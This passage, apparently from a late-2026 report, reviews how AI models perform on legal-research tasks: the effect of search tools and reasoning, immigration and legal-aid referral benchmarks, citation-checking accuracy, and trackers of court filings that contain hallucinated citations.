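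The experiment isolates the effect of tools better than that of reasoning. No model ran with thinking off, and the runs with tools also gave the models many more turns to think. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model with search only, thinking only, both, and neither. Zhao and colleagues came close to this design on general questions, and found that more reasoning effort helped GPT-5 mini only when it could search. If the same is true in law, lawyers gain more from a model's reasoning when it can also search a database.

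More turns and tool calls were not associated with better results. Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of any model, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 and was fully correct far less often. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 met every criterion after 174 tool calls but failed because it cited no authority. These comparisons are between models, so they do not show that a given model would do as well with fewer searches.

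Some of the remaining errors look like failures of analysis. Models were fully correct on 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile multiple or conflicting authorities, and on 29.9% of the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still valid were no harder than average, with 28.7% answered fully correctly, so search seems to help with superseded law when the question signals that the law may have changed. The administrative law exam gave o3 no such signal, and a model with a search tool might not have checked *Chevron* either.

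A model can also make errors on the way to a correct answer. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) examined legal agents, which are models that use tools to complete a task in several steps. On average, 68% of their correct answers to objective questions followed steps that contained at least one false statement of law. Such a figure is likely when a task takes many steps. If each of 20 steps had a 5.5% chance of containing a false statement, about 68% of answers would follow at least one. The finding still matters to a lawyer who plans to reuse the research notes as well as the conclusion.

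### Recent rules and local services

Search helps less when the relevant law is scattered. On Vals AI's immigration questions, the best model with web search met 43.1% of the criteria on rules from 2025 and 2026. Immigration agencies often change policy through memos, which are harder to find than statutes. Search raised scores most on employers' questions, by 10.4 points on average. One reason is that, without search, no model's answers reflected a March 2026 change in how immigration authorities enforce the rules on checking employees' right to work.

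Claude Fable 5.1 led the main ranking with 75.4% of the criteria met, but only 26.3% of its answers were fully correct. Every model was better at explaining general rules than at applying them to the asker's situation. So the best models of late 2026 still often state the law correctly but apply it wrongly, even though reasoning should be best at correcting this kind of error.

Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems and found a different gap, with local referrals lagging behind legal explanations. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported the results on 10 November 2026. The 252 scenarios concerned state law in six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could search the web and ask questions.

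The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a specific service, such as a local legal aid office. Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.37%, so no model reached the 80% threshold that Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

The models may have been able to find the local offices. For 21 of the 23 models, at least 70% of final responses included a national directory, which is a safe answer but leaves the user to work out which office serves their area. A clearer instruction may help a model that stops at the directory more than better knowledge or longer reasoning would.

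### Checking citations with a model

Models can also use search to catch errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested this on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appeal briefs, with errors planted in half of the brief excerpts. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without tools and 84.4% when it could search a legal database and the web over many steps. However, only 40.8% of the passages it flagged with tools contained a known error. For Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, that figure was 76.1%, but it found only 62.8% of the errors.

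With tools, GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Official page numbers are often available only in paid databases. The result for misdescribed cases may overstate the model's ability, because many of those test items came from a set of 300 in which only 42 were correct, so a model that flagged everything would have done well on them.

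Gaps in the database also caused false alarms. The free database the models searched lacked entries for 132 of the genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9% of these as hallucinated, while GPT-5, which often searched elsewhere, marked 25.0%.

### Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving hallucinated material. It had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

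Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace that would bring the quarter to about 200, although some cases may be added late. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. *Who Checks the Citations?*, from June, describes such filings as growing steadily, but its chart shows a cumulative count, which can't fall even when there are fewer new cases.

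The count cannot give an error rate for any model. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that no court noticed or discussed. Nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI, either. A thousand filings with invented citations would be a rate of 10% if there were 10,000 AI-assisted filings, but 1% if there were 100,000. Courts also have little reason to establish which model a party used, let alone whether thinking was switched on.
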